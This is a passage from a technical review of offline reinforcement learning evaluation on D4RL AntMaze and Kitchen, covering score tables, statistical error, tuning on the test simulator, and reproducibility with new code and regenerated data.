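*Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares many of these policies on the four harder AntMaze datasets. DQL, a multi-step diffusion policy, averages 81.3. Three one-step flow policies average 79.0 (FQL), 84.6 (OFQL) and 83.9 (BFQ, the paper's own method). In the table below, a dash marks a value missing from the published results table.

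| Method | Version | Checkpoint | `umaze` | `umaze-diverse` | `medium-play` | `medium-diverse` | `large-play` | `large-diverse` | Average of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 2020 | v0 | After 500,000 steps | 65.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CQL, 2020 | v0 | After 500,000 steps | 74.0 | 84.0 | 61.2 | 53.7 | 15.8 | 14.9 | 36.4 |
| IQL, 2021 | v0 | – | 87.5 | 62.2 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 57.1 |
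| IQL, re-tuned in 2023 | v2 | Last | 83.3 | 70.6 | 64.6 | 61.7 | 42.5 | 27.6 | 49.1 |
| ReBRAC, 2023 | v2 | Last | 97.8 | 88.3 | 84.0 | 76.3 | 60.4 | 54.4 | 68.8 |
| DQL, as listed in 2026 | – | – | – | – | 86.0 | 94.7 | 83.3 | 61.3 | 81.3 |
| FQL, as listed in 2026 | – | – | – | – | 78.0 | 71.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 79.0 |
| OFQL, as listed in 2026 | – | – | – | – | 88.1 | 90.2 | 84.0 | 76.1 | 84.6 |
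| BFQ, 2026 | – | – | – | – | 87.0 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 76.1 | 83.9 |

*Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports an average of 75.8 over all six v2 datasets, a point below ReBRAC's. The paper averages the last ten evaluations of each run, which gives steadier scores than using a single checkpoint.

Scores on Kitchen barely changed for several years, then rose sharply with diffusion planners. These planners generate a sequence of future states, and another network may then infer the actions that connect them. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) has the highest scores in the next table. *ACL-QL* (2024), which adjusts the strength of CQL's penalty during training, is typical of the earlier period.

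| Method | `complete` | `partial` | `mixed` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, in Fu and colleagues | 33.8 | 33.8 | 47.5 |
| Cloning, in Kostrikov and colleagues | 65.0 | 38.0 | 51.5 |
| CQL, 2020 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| IQL, 2021 | 62.5 | 46.3 | 51.0 |
| *ACL-QL*, six runs | 51.1 | 52.4 | 53.8 |
| Best diffusion planner, 2026 | – | 96.6 | 74.5 |

### Which datasets still separate methods

`umaze` no longer separates the stronger methods. ReBRAC scored 97.8 on it, and the four methods in *Flow Matching with Injected Noise for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored between 96 and 98. Some papers, such as *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026), now leave out both U-shaped datasets, including `umaze-diverse`, where scores still vary widely. In one comparison in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization*, scores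 on `umaze-diverse` range from 3.0 to 75.0.

The medium and large mazes also have room for improvement. *Flow Matching with Injected Noise* trained its four methods further in the simulator after offline training. Their scores rose from about 61 to between 95 and 97 on `medium-diverse`, and from about 72 to between 90 and 95 on `large-play`. The same kinds of policy can therefore solve these mazes almost every time, so the robot and the simulator do not explain the lower offline scores.

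The best score on Kitchen's `partial` dataset, 96.6, is close to the maximum. The best score on `mixed`, 74.5, is close to 75, the score of the best demonstrations in that dataset. The paper reports a standard error of 0.3 for this score and 500 evaluation episodes per task. If the error describes variation between those episodes, fewer than one in ten can have ended with all four subtasks complete. The planner would then be reproducing the best demonstrations reliably but seldom completing more subtasks than they do.

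### The error from testing a policy

An AntMaze episode either succeeds or fails, so the success rate has the same random error as a series of coin tosses. With a true success rate p and n independent episodes, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

A success rate of 80 per cent over 100 episodes has a standard error of 4 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √2 × 4, or about 5.7 points. Two equally good methods will therefore differ by more than 11 points about once in 20 comparisons, even without any variation between training runs.

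The number of test episodes varies widely between recent papers. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts successes over 100 episodes, and *Mixed-Density Diffuser* (2025) uses 150. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) tests five trained policies for 50 episodes each, and *DPDP* (2026) tests five for 1,000 episodes each.

| Episodes in total | Standard error at 80% success | Standard error of a difference |
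|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 150 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 250 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

*DPDP* justifies testing each run on 1,000 episodes by noting that this resolves the success rate to 0.1 percentage points, the smallest possible difference between two scores. The standard error of one run's score is larger, at about 1.3 points for a policy that succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

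### The error from training a policy

Training the same method again with a different seed produces a different policy, and this often matters more than the number of test episodes. If the true success rates of trained policies have a standard deviation of σ, then K runs with n episodes each give an average with a standard error of about

√(σ² / K + p(1 − p) / (K × n)).

ReBRAC's training runs varied much more on some AntMaze datasets than on others. On `umaze`, its ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Testing error alone would produce about 1.5 points at that success rate, so there is no sign that the policies differed. On `large-play`, the standard deviation was 26.1 points, very little of which came from testing error. The standard error of the average is 8.3 points, and an unlimited number of test episodes would reduce it only to 8.1, so reducing it substantially would require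 more training runs. With five runs that varied as much, the error would be over 11 points, however many test episodes were used.

Kostrikov and colleagues' paper shows this variation in two sets of offline IQL scores, one from the main comparison and one for agents about to continue training online. On `umaze-diverse`, the scores are 62.2 and 75.0, and on `large-play` they are 39.6 and 25.5. The totals over six datasets are much closer, at 378.0 and 370.1, because increases on some datasets offset decreases on others. A small lead on one dataset is therefore weak evidence, and the same lead in an average over six deserves more weight.

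Published tables can hide this because the number after "±" means different things in different papers. It is the standard deviation between runs in the ReBRAC paper and the standard error in *Improving Diffusion Planners*. For ten runs, the standard deviation is about three times the standard error.

Choosing the highest of several scores adds an upward bias. If ten methods all have a true success rate of 80 per cent and each score has a standard error of 4 points, the highest score will be about 86 on average. The same bias occurs when a researcher evaluates one policy at ten points in training and reports the best score, if the policy's true success rate stays at 80 per cent and each evaluation uses new episodes. *Q-Flow* (2026) avoids this for its own method by reporting the score at the last training step, but it takes some of its competitors' scores from other papers.

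### Errors from copying

Copying scores is common, and it introduces mistakes that standard errors don't measure. The ReBRAC paper's AntMaze table uses v2 data, but its CQL scores are the same as those from 2020, which came from v0. *Improving Diffusion Planners* lists the same four CQL scores for the harder mazes in reverse order, so CQL appears to score 61.2 on `large-diverse` and 14.9 on `medium-play`. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning* lists an average of 73.6 for the SRPO method, but its four scores average 65.7.

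Papers can also keep using a weak early baseline for years. For behavior cloning on Kitchen's `complete` dataset, Fu and colleagues list 33.8 and Kostrikov and colleagues list 65.0. *ACL-QL* still compares its own score of 51.1 with the 33.8, although 51.1 is well below 65.0.

### Better summaries of a few runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested how misleading results from a few runs can be. They trained each of five methods 100 times on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs, treating each sample as a separate paper's results. The median score across games, the usual summary on that benchmark, varied so much between small samples that two methods could appear in the wrong order. Comparing medians reliably required about 50 to 100 runs. The scoring rule also affected comparisons.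 When they scored an older method by its maximum over evaluations, its result rose far above that of a newer method that had been scored by the same rule and reported as better.

They recommend four tools:

- **Interquartile mean.** Pool the scores of all runs on all tasks, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. A few extreme scores then have little effect.
- **Bootstrap interval.** For each task, draw as many runs as there were originally, allowing repeats, and recompute the summary. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. This worked well with ten runs per task, but with three the intervals were too narrow.
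- **Performance profile.** For every possible score, plot the share of runs that exceed it.
- **Probability of improvement.** Estimate how often a random run of one method beats a random run of another on the same task, and average over tasks. This ignores the size of the lead.

The interquartile mean can hide failed runs on AntMaze. If six of eight runs score 80 and two score 0, the mean is 60, but the interquartile mean is 80 because it drops both failures. When runs from all six datasets are pooled, it also tends to drop the easy `umaze` runs at the top and the failed large-maze runs at the bottom. A performance profile includes every run, so the failures remain visible.

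ReBRAC leads the re-tuned IQL by 17.9 points on `large-play`. If the scores of both methods roughly follow a bell curve, the probability of improvement, meaning the chance that a single ReBRAC run beats a single IQL run, is about 75 per cent. The paper publishes profiles and probabilities of improvement, but they pool AntMaze with the walking, running and robotic-hand tasks.

### Which gains exceed the noise

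Where papers give the spread between runs, the error in a gain can be estimated. The estimates below treat each spread as a standard deviation over ten runs for ReBRAC and IQL, and over an assumed five for the others.

| Comparison | Datasets | Gain in average score | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC over re-tuned IQL | All six | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| OFQL over ReBRAC | Four harder | 15.8 | 3.3 |
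| OFQL over FQL | Four harder | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| OFQL over DQL | Four harder | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| OFQL over BFQ | Four harder | 0.7 | 1.8 |

ReBRAC's gain over IQL is the best-supported improvement in the series. The gain is about eight times its standard error, and both methods used the same data, checkpoint rule and number of runs. OFQL's gain over ReBRAC is also too large to be random error, but the two scores come from different papers, so differences in data version, checkpoint or tuning may explain part of the gain.

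The order of the leading flow and diffusion policies is uncertain. OFQL and BFQ are statistically indistinguishable. OFQL's leads over FQL and DQL are a little over twice their standard errors, which would be suggestive if these comparisons had been chosen in advance. But OFQL has the highest average of more than a dozen methods in its table, so that average probably overstates its performance. It also trails FQL by 7 points on `large-diverse`.

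The older gains have no published spreads. CQL scored 61.2 and 53.7 on the medium mazes, where cloning scored 0, and chance can't plausibly explain differences that large. IQL's leads of 24 and 33 points over CQL in the large mazes are probably real too, since they agree with each other. IQL's 10-point lead on `medium-play` could be noise, and CQL's lead on `umaze-diverse` could be too, since IQL's two scores there differ by 13 points.

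On Kitchen, the changes between 2020 and 2024 are mostly within statistical error. *ACL-QL* beats CQL by 7.3, 2.6 and 2.8 points on `complete`, `partial` and `mixed`. If CQL's four runs varied as much as *ACL-QL*'s six, the standard errors of those gains are about 4.1, 3.7 and 3.3. The diffusion planners' gains, from about 50 to 96.6 on `partial` and from about 51 to 74.5 on `mixed`, are far larger than random variation of this size could produce.

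## Tuning on the test simulator

A gain that is too large to be random error can still come from better settings rather than a better method. Every method in the previous section has settings that a researcher must choose before training, such as the discount factor or how strongly the policy is held to the recorded actions. Researchers usually train policies with many settings, run each one in the simulator, and report the best score. The choice of settings therefore relies on trials in the same environment as the final test, even though the training is offline.

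*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) calls this online policy selection. The resulting scores are too optimistic for a user who can't try many policies, such as a hospital that has to commit to one treatment policy. They can also mislead a researcher comparing two methods if one had more tries.

Testing policies during tuning can use far more experience than the dataset contains. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tried about 200 settings for most combinations of method and dataset, and tested each policy for 100 episodes. In the medium and large AntMaze mazes, that is about 20,000 episodes for each method on each dataset, or up to 20 million steps, while each D4RL dataset for these mazes has a million.

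### D4RL's separate tuning tasks

Fu and colleagues saw this problem in 2020 and proposed a remedy. Researchers would tune their methods on one group of tasks, then report scores on another group without further tuning:

| Domain | Tasks for tuning | Tasks for final scores |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | The six standard datasets | Six counterparts with "eval" in their names |
| Maze2D | The three standard datasets | Three counterparts with "eval" in their names |
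| Adroit (robotic hand) | Twirling a pen, opening a door | Hammering a nail, moving a ball |
| Gym-MuJoCo (walking and running) | HalfCheetah, Walker2d | Hopper, Ant |

The published split has no row for Franka Kitchen, Flow or CARLA, although Fu and colleagues describe it as covering every domain. On Kitchen, a researcher would have to invent a split, for example by tuning on `partial` and reporting results on `mixed`. These two datasets contain the same recordings and share three of their four targets, so this would be a weak test of whether settings tuned on one dataset work on another.

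No one appears to have published a count of how many papers followed the split, but it had little effect on AntMaze. All the AntMaze scores in the previous section come from the six standard datasets, which are the ones for tuning. They include Fu and colleagues' own first scores, which were published without any for the "eval" mazes. Papers were still reporting scores on the tuning datasets in 2026, for example *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* and *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation*.

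A score on a tuning task does not prove that the researchers tuned on it. Fu and colleagues, for instance, mostly used default settings. But *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) found that many papers report final scores after extensive tuning in the test environment, and that the amount of tuning varies between papers. This also affects tables with borrowed scores, such as the AntMaze comparison in *Q-Flow*, because each borrowed score reflects the tuning in its original paper. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of bus control, still describes tuning in the "real environment" as common in offline RL.

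An experiment by Omi and colleagues suggests how much scores would fall if researchers chose settings on other tasks. For each of six methods, they took the median value of each numerical setting across the best tenth of trials on one group of environments, then used these values unchanged on environments outside the group. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the average return in the dataset, the interquartile mean was 0.47 with a software library's default settings, 0.70 with the transferred settings and 0.93 with full tuning on each task. The transferred settings therefore gave about half of the gain from full tuning.

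The loss under D4RL's split could be larger, because Omi and colleagues had many more tuning tasks than D4RL offers in any one domain, which should make their settings more robust. It could also be smaller, because D4RL's "eval" mazes use the same robot as the standard ones, so good settings may carry over more easily.

### How the number of tries changes the winner

A researcher who tunes only on other tasks in effect tries a single policy on the test task, while one who tunes in the test simulator can try as many as they can run. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov argue that real users fall between these extremes, so papers should report how a method performs at different online evaluation budgets, meaning the number of policies a user may run in the real environment before choosing one.

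They demonstrated the effect with results from NeoRL, another offline RL benchmark, which has published scores for every setting tried. The table shows results on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. Each value is the expected return of the best policy tried when the user picks policies at random. CRR and BREMEN are two other offline RL methods.

| Policies tried | BC | CQL | CRR | BREMEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
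| 1 | 1794 | 1773 | 1013 | 883 |
| 2 | 2057 | 1954 | 1339 | 1148 |
| 3 | 2179 | 2072 | 1477 | 1318 |
| 4 | – | 2161 | 1545 | 1439 |
| 8 | – | 2391 | 1636 | 1691 |
| Final score | 2179 | 2832 | 1668 | 1795 |
| Settings in the search | 3 | 30 | 12 | 12 |

Behavioural cloning narrowly leads CQL with one try, 1794 to 1773, but CQL leads by 2832 to 2179 after full tuning. If a paper reported only the final scores, CQL would look clearly better, but a user with three tries would do better with cloning.

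The final scores are also an unequal comparison, because the search covered 30 settings for CQL and only three for cloning. Cloning might have improved with 27 more. But the winner can change even when both methods get the same number of settings. CRR and BREMEN each had 12, and CRR leads with up to four tries, while BREMEN leads with eight.

### Expected online performance

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov call the quantity in this table expected online performance. They adapted it from a method for reporting results in natural language processing. Computing it requires no training beyond the original search.

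Suppose that a search produces N policies with scores v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ ⋯ ≤ v_N, all different. A user draws b of them at random, with each draw independent of the others, and keeps the best. The best score is at most vᵢ only if every draw is at most vᵢ. A single draw satisfies this with probability i/N, so all b draws do with probability (i/N)ᵇ. The probability that the best score is exactly vᵢ is the difference between this value and the one for the next lower score. Weighting each score by its probability gives

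expected best score = sum over i of vᵢ × [(i/N)ᵇ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵇ].

For three policies that score 20, 50 and 80, the calculation is:

| Budget | Chance that 20 is the best | Chance that 50 is the best | Chance that 80 is the best | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | 63.3 |
| 3 | 1/27 | 7/27 | 19/27 | 70 |

The expected best score with three tries is 70 rather than 80 because independent draws can pick the same policy more than once. Allowing repeats is appropriate if the three scores represent a wider range of settings from which the user draws afresh. A user who tried each of the three policies once would always find the one that scores 80. In the Hopper table, cloning's expected best with three tries equals its final score, so either those figures exclude repeats or the final scores are also expected values.

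The winner can also change with the budget. In the same example, a second method that scores 55 with every setting would beat the first by 55 to 50 on a budget of one, but lose on a budget of two. As the budget grows, the advantage shifts from methods that are insensitive to their settings to methods with a few excellent settings.

The result depends on which settings the researcher includes. Adding three settings that score 0 to the first method's search would lower its expected score with one try from 50 to 25, even with the same algorithm. A low score with few tries can therefore mean that a method is sensitive to its settings or that the researcher searched too widely.

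To check whether their finding held when every method had the same search budget, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov trained CQL, TD3+BC and cloning on simulated stock trading, energy management and industrial control. They averaged results over 100 test episodes and three seeds. Cloning was again competitive when the user could try only a few policies. They did not test AntMaze or Kitchen. They caution that the measure suits high-risk uses poorly, since it counts only the best policy and ignores any harm the others do during testing.

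### Counting episodes instead of policies

Expected online performance is calculated as if running a policy once gave its true score. In AntMaze, a single episode shows only whether the robot reached the goal. If one policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, a user who runs each once and breaks ties at random will pick the better policy only 60 per cent of the time.

Jackson and colleagues therefore measure the budget in episodes. They first distinguish four settings that papers often mix together:

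- **Zero-shot offline RL.** The researcher trains one policy offline and deploys it without any trials.
- **Selection before deployment.** The researcher trains several policies offline, tests them in the environment for a limited number of episodes, and deploys the best.
- **Selection after deployment.** The researcher deploys one of several policies and may switch to another depending on how it performs.
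- **Offline-to-online RL.** The researcher trains one policy offline and continues to train it on new experience.

According to Jackson and colleagues, many offline RL papers use selection before deployment without saying so and without stating a limit on the number of episodes. They also define a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each of its settings, and these ranges must be the same for every dataset. Otherwise, a researcher could use what amounts to a different method on each task. ReBRAC's published settings vary between datasets, so under this rule it has to search one common range.

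Their protocol simulates the tuning:

1. Draw settings at random from the method's range and train a policy with each. The main experiments trained 20 policies per method and dataset.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the return of each episode.
3. Draw eight of the policies and let a bandit algorithm choose which to test next. Each test draws one of the policy's stored returns. The bandit picks the policy with the highest plausible average, which is its average so far plus a margin that shrinks with every test.
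4. After each number of episodes, note which policy the bandit considers best and record that policy's true average.
5. Repeat the last two steps, 500 times in the main experiments, and average the results.

The output is a curve of performance against the number of test episodes. The right-hand end of the curve, where tuning is practically unlimited, corresponds to the usual published score.

They applied this to ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets. Three datasets involve walking or running (`hopper-medium`, `halfcheetah-medium-expert` and `walker2d-medium-replay`), and three involve twirling a pen with a robotic hand (`pen-human`, `pen-cloned` and `pen-expert`). The others are `kitchen-mixed`, `maze2d-large` and `antmaze-large-diverse`. They took the settings from the ranges in each algorithm's original paper.

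No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC, which adds imitation penalties to an actor-critic method, scored highest on five of them for at least one number of episodes. IQL, which learns values only for recorded actions, did so on four. Jackson and colleagues recommend both as baselines. These results are less one-sided than those in the ReBRAC paper, where ReBRAC had a large lead on AntMaze, though they cover a different mix of tasks. The test may also have put ReBRAC at a disadvantage on AntMaze, because Jackson and colleagues list its discount factor as 0.99, while the ReBRAC paper used 0.999 there.

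### Model-based methods outside locomotion

Three of the ten algorithms, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, learn a model of the environment and train the policy partly on simulated experience from it. On the six datasets that do not involve walking or running, none of them ranked above sixth or beat cloning at any number of episodes, even though Jackson and colleagues, following earlier work, gave them the environment's true rule for when an episode ends.

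The papers that introduced these methods tested them only on locomotion tasks. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the methods are overfitted to those tasks, and attribute part of the failure to the ranges of settings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the algorithms would perform in a maze with settings chosen for mazes.

The way the policy learns from the model also matters. When Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's model with ReBRAC's policy training, the combination beat the three older model-based methods on six of the nine datasets. They also built a model-free method, TD3-AWR, by replacing ReBRAC's imitation term with IQL's weighted version. Its curve stayed above ReBRAC's on six datasets and above IQL's on seven.

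These gains need testing on other tasks because Jackson and colleagues chose ReBRAC and IQL as components based on their results on the nine datasets, then evaluated the combination on the same nine. A fixed tuning budget does not prevent researchers from designing a method around the test tasks.

### Distractor policies

Some of the curves dip before they rise, even though more testing should lead to a better choice. Using ReBRAC on `hopper-medium`, Jackson and colleagues traced the dips to what they call distractor policies, a cluster of policies with lower average returns than the best policies but higher returns in their best episodes.

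For example, suppose a steady policy scores 80 in every episode, and a distractor scores 100 in 40 per cent of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 64. After one episode each, the distractor looks better 40 per cent of the time. With three such distractors, at least one looks better 78 per cent of the time. As the bandit tries each policy for the first time, it tries more distractors, so its choice can get worse. The dip grew when Jackson and colleagues gave the bandit more policies to choose from, so a user with few test episodes may do better with fewer candidates.

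A Kitchen policy that usually completes no subtasks but sometimes completes all four could be a distractor when compared with a policy that always completes three. This can't happen in AntMaze, where no episode scores more than 1, so a weaker policy can look better only through a lucky run of successes.

### When simulator tuning is a fair test

A reasonable defence of tuning in the simulator is that it measures a method's potential. Omi and colleagues take this position, describing their goal as comparing algorithms after adequate tuning. Comparing methods at their default settings would partly measure how well someone had chosen the defaults. Selecting among trained policies also can't teach the Ant a route through the maze, so if one of 200 policies reaches the goal reliably, the method must have learned the route from the data.

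This defence answers the objection if the claim is about a method's potential and every method has had a comparable search. On the 49 datasets where Omi and colleagues compared published settings with their own, IQL was behind BCQ before tuning and ahead of it afterwards. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found a case in the NeoRL results where BCQ led until its search ended at 13 settings, and a competitor overtook it with 14 or more. When a carefully tuned new method is compared with baselines that use old settings, the difference in scores can reflect the researchers' tuning effort as much as the method.

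Extra training runs cannot fix this, because scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92 per cent of the method and dataset combinations that Omi and colleagues examined. They recommend trying 25 to 50 settings as a practical compromise. On the continuous-control tasks, which include AntMaze and Kitchen, most of the improvement came within that number, but the ranking of methods took more settings to stabilise.

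The best of many scores is biased upwards, so measuring potential fairly also requires new training runs with the chosen settings. Omi and colleagues retrained with settings at the 95th percentile of each search, using five seeds for each.

The defence fails if the claim is that a method suits situations where trials are expensive or dangerous, because the score after one or a few tries matters more there. ReBRAC's lead over IQL on AntMaze is good evidence about potential, since the ReBRAC paper tuned both methods. It does not show which method a user should choose if the first policy has to work.

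### Choosing a policy from the data alone

A user without a simulator needs a way to rank policies from recorded data. The easiest is to compare the values that each policy's own value function predicts. *From Observation to Intervention* did this for a system that decides how long buses should wait at stops. The average predicted value at the end of training clearly separated the good policies from the bad ones.

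This can work only if training limits overestimates. In the corridor from the first section, overestimating the value of the jump would rank the policy that always fails first.

Fitted Q evaluation trains a separate value function for each finished policy. It applies Bellman updates to the recorded data, using the policy's choice for the next action, and ranks policies by their predicted value in the starting states. According to Omi and colleagues, Paine and colleagues found in an early study of 2,560 policies that the method often ranked them well. But Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the method substantially overestimated values in several domains in that study, and that it has its own settings, which Paine and colleagues tuned online.

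On their trading, energy and industrial tasks, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared fitted Q evaluation with two simpler measures: the Bellman error and the average distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. No measure was best on every task, and choosing at random was sometimes as good when the user could test only a few policies. The distance to recorded actions often did reasonably well, but it favours policies that resemble behavioural cloning, so it may pass over one that has learned to do much better than the data.

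Fellows and colleagues propose a different approach, TOReL, which works with existing methods such as IQL and ReBRAC. It trains several models of the environment on the dataset, choosing their settings by the models' prediction error and how much the models disagree. It then runs each candidate policy inside the models and selects the one with the highest median return. Fellows and colleagues report that TOReL matched or beat selection by fitted Q evaluation and, without using any test episodes, performed comparably to or better than the bandit of Jackson and colleagues.

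If this holds on AntMaze, it would remove the main reason for tuning in the simulator. But AntMaze is hard for learned models, because they have to predict hundreds of steps to show whether the Ant reaches the goal, and small errors accumulate. Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that value estimates are biased where the data cover little of the environment, but they argue that the models also disagree more in those cases, so the user at least has a warning.

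*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) addresses how to choose the evaluation model. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects a policy during online training instead. It trains a varied set of policies offline, predicts how much each would improve with further training, and fine-tunes the most promising one, switching if another policy's prediction becomes higher. This method uses new experience both to select a policy and to train it, so its results belong with those of offline-to-online methods.

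## Repeating the results with new code and regenerated data

Published results for the same method on the same task can come from different experiments, because researchers rewrite algorithms for new software, simulators change, and the Farama Foundation has regenerated the AntMaze data from scratch. Repeating an experiment after such changes helps show whether a ranking reflects the methods or one combination of code and data.

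### What can change under the same name

| What changes | How it can affect an AntMaze score |
|---|---|
| Simulator version | MuJoCo calculates motion numerically, so the same policy can take a different path in another version |
| Time limit | An Ant that needs 800 steps succeeds with a limit of 1,000 and fails with a limit of 700 |
| Dataset version | D4RL's `antmaze-large-play-v2` and Minari's `antmaze/large-play-v2` are different recordings |
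| Network size | Common implementations have between two and five hidden layers |
| State normalisation | Some implementations rescale every number in the observation to a similar range, and others don't |
| Checkpoint rule | A paper may report the best score during training or the score at the end |

Younis and colleagues point out that two scores aren't comparable if they were obtained with different time limits or simulator versions, and that the difference can't be detected from a file containing only transitions.

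### New code on the original data

Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022), in *CORL*, implemented several offline RL algorithms, each in a single file, so that readers could see details that larger libraries hide. They ran each algorithm on D4RL with four seeds, using the settings from its original paper.

In Tarasov and colleagues' reproduction, IQL's scores in the harder mazes were almost the same as Kostrikov and colleagues' on the same v0 data. At the last checkpoint, IQL scored 71.5 on `medium-play` and 40.8 on `large-play`, compared with 71.2 and 39.6. CQL scored 0 on both datasets, whereas the original CQL paper reported 61.2 and 15.8. Tarasov and colleagues described their results as closely matching the originals, which is wrong for CQL on AntMaze.

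An expanded 2023 version of the paper uses v2 data. In it, CQL reached 59.0 on `medium-play` and 28.8 on `large-play` after offline training. The new data are probably not the main reason for the difference, because IQL, TD3+BC and cloning had similar best-checkpoint scores on v0 and v2. On `large-play`, for example, IQL scored 53.0 with v0 and 53.5 with v2. A change in CQL's code or settings is more likely. The 2023 version gives CQL's value network five hidden layers on AntMaze and converts the rewards to −5 and 5, whereas most of the other methods in the paper subtract 1 from the rewards. Tarasov and colleagues also warn that settings don't always transfer from one deep-learning framework to another. A low CQL score in a comparison may therefore come from the implementation.

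### Best and last checkpoints

Tarasov and colleagues report both the best score during training and the last one. In their 2022 runs, the choice was worth about 13 points to IQL:

| IQL on v0 data | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| `umaze` | 74.5 | 87.0 |
| `medium-play` | 71.5 | 86.0 |
| `large-play` | 40.8 | 53.0 |

Each of these runs had 200 tests of 100 episodes, so luck could raise the best score considerably. With a constant success rate of 71.5 per cent, the best test would average about 83 per cent, and with a rate of 40.8 per cent, it would average about 54. Luck could therefore account for most of the gap on `medium-play` and all of it on `large-play`, whereas the usual argument for the best checkpoint is that some methods get worse late in training, so the last score understates what they achieved.

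On the original data, reporting the best checkpoint instead of the last one changes the algorithms' scores more than their order. In the 2023 version, the best-checkpoint averages are 86.7 for ReBRAC, 72.0 for IQL, 61.8 for CQL and 31.4 for AWAC. In its separate table of agents that will go on to train online, the averages at the end of offline training are 80.0, 56.3, 48.4 and 18.1, respectively. AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) trains its policy by weighted imitation, as IQL does, but it also estimates the values of actions that its own policy chooses, and those actions may be missing from the data.

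### Where ReBRAC's gain came from

*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests ReBRAC's changes to TD3+BC by removing one at a time. It also adds some of them individually to a tuned TD3+BC. The table shows average AntMaze scores over four seeds:

| Design choice | ReBRAC without it (75.3 with everything) | TD3+BC with only this added (27.9 before) |
|---|---|---|
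| Layer normalisation in the value network | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| A third hidden layer | 18.1 | 44.1 |
| Discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99 | 21.0 | 17.5 |
| Penalty in the value update | 72.2 | – |

The paper cites a parallel study that found that normalising the numbers between layers helps keep value estimates from becoming extreme outside the data. In the corridor from the first section, this normalisation would limit how far the estimate for the unseen jump could drift.

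How much each design choice adds to the score depends on which others are present. Removing layer normalisation from ReBRAC lowers its score by 75 points, but adding it to TD3+BC gains only 8. The higher discount factor lowers TD3+BC's score, yet ReBRAC loses 54 points without it. These experiments also keep most other settings fixed, so a version without one component might recover if retuned.

The second penalty, which distinguishes ReBRAC's objective from TD3+BC's, adds only about 3 points. Keeping the policy close to the data is still essential, because the average falls to 0.1 without the imitation term in the policy's objective. ReBRAC uses larger batches (more transitions per training update) on the walking and running tasks, where they help, but on AntMaze they cut its average to 41.0.

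These results affect how to interpret ReBRAC's lead over IQL. The paper tuned only two of IQL's settings, so IQL did not get the deeper networks or the higher discount factor. Part of the lead may come from improvements that would also help IQL, and the paper lists trying them on other methods as future work.

In *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) tested IQL and AWAC with larger networks. Their networks had up to five layers of 1,024 units, or a more modern design of similar capacity, while many implementations use policies with two hidden layers of 256 units. They also trained five value networks and, when it helped, sampled 50 actions from the policy at test time and chose the one with the highest estimated value.

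With the modern design, IQL averaged 77.2 on the original v0 AntMaze data and AWAC averaged 70.8. AWAC scored 85.6 on `medium-play` and 42.2 on `large-play`. It had ended training at 0 on both datasets in Tarasov and colleagues' 2022 runs, so its failure there was not inherent in the algorithm. But network size was only one of several changes. Choosing among 50 actions accounts for 6 points of AWAC's average and 12 points of IQL's, and Cetin and colleagues searched for good settings on each task.

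Cetin and colleagues' experiments on other simulated robots better isolate the effect of network size. Adding recordings from other tasks to AWAC's training data lowered its average score from 88.9 to 69.1. Enlarging only the policy network recovered most of the lost score, while enlarging only the value network helped much less. They suggest that AntMaze benefits from large policies for a similar reason, since its data come from a controller with many different goals.

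### How the Farama Foundation regenerated D4RL

The original D4RL files depend on versions of MuJoCo's Python interface and the Gym library that nobody maintains, and they do not record the settings used to generate them. Regenerating the AntMaze data with the original scripts requires a saved walking policy and, according to D4RL's guide, a specific modified copy of another library to load that policy.

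The Farama Foundation regenerated the data for Minari by following the original procedures with maintained software. The new combination of planner and walking policy reached the goal in more than 80 per cent of episodes. The generation scripts are public, and each dataset records its random seeds and required software versions. Minari checks whether the installed software matches those versions.

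The Farama Foundation's *Medium-Play*, which documents version 1 of that dataset, shows several differences from the original:

| | Original `medium-play` | Regenerated `medium-play`, version 1 |
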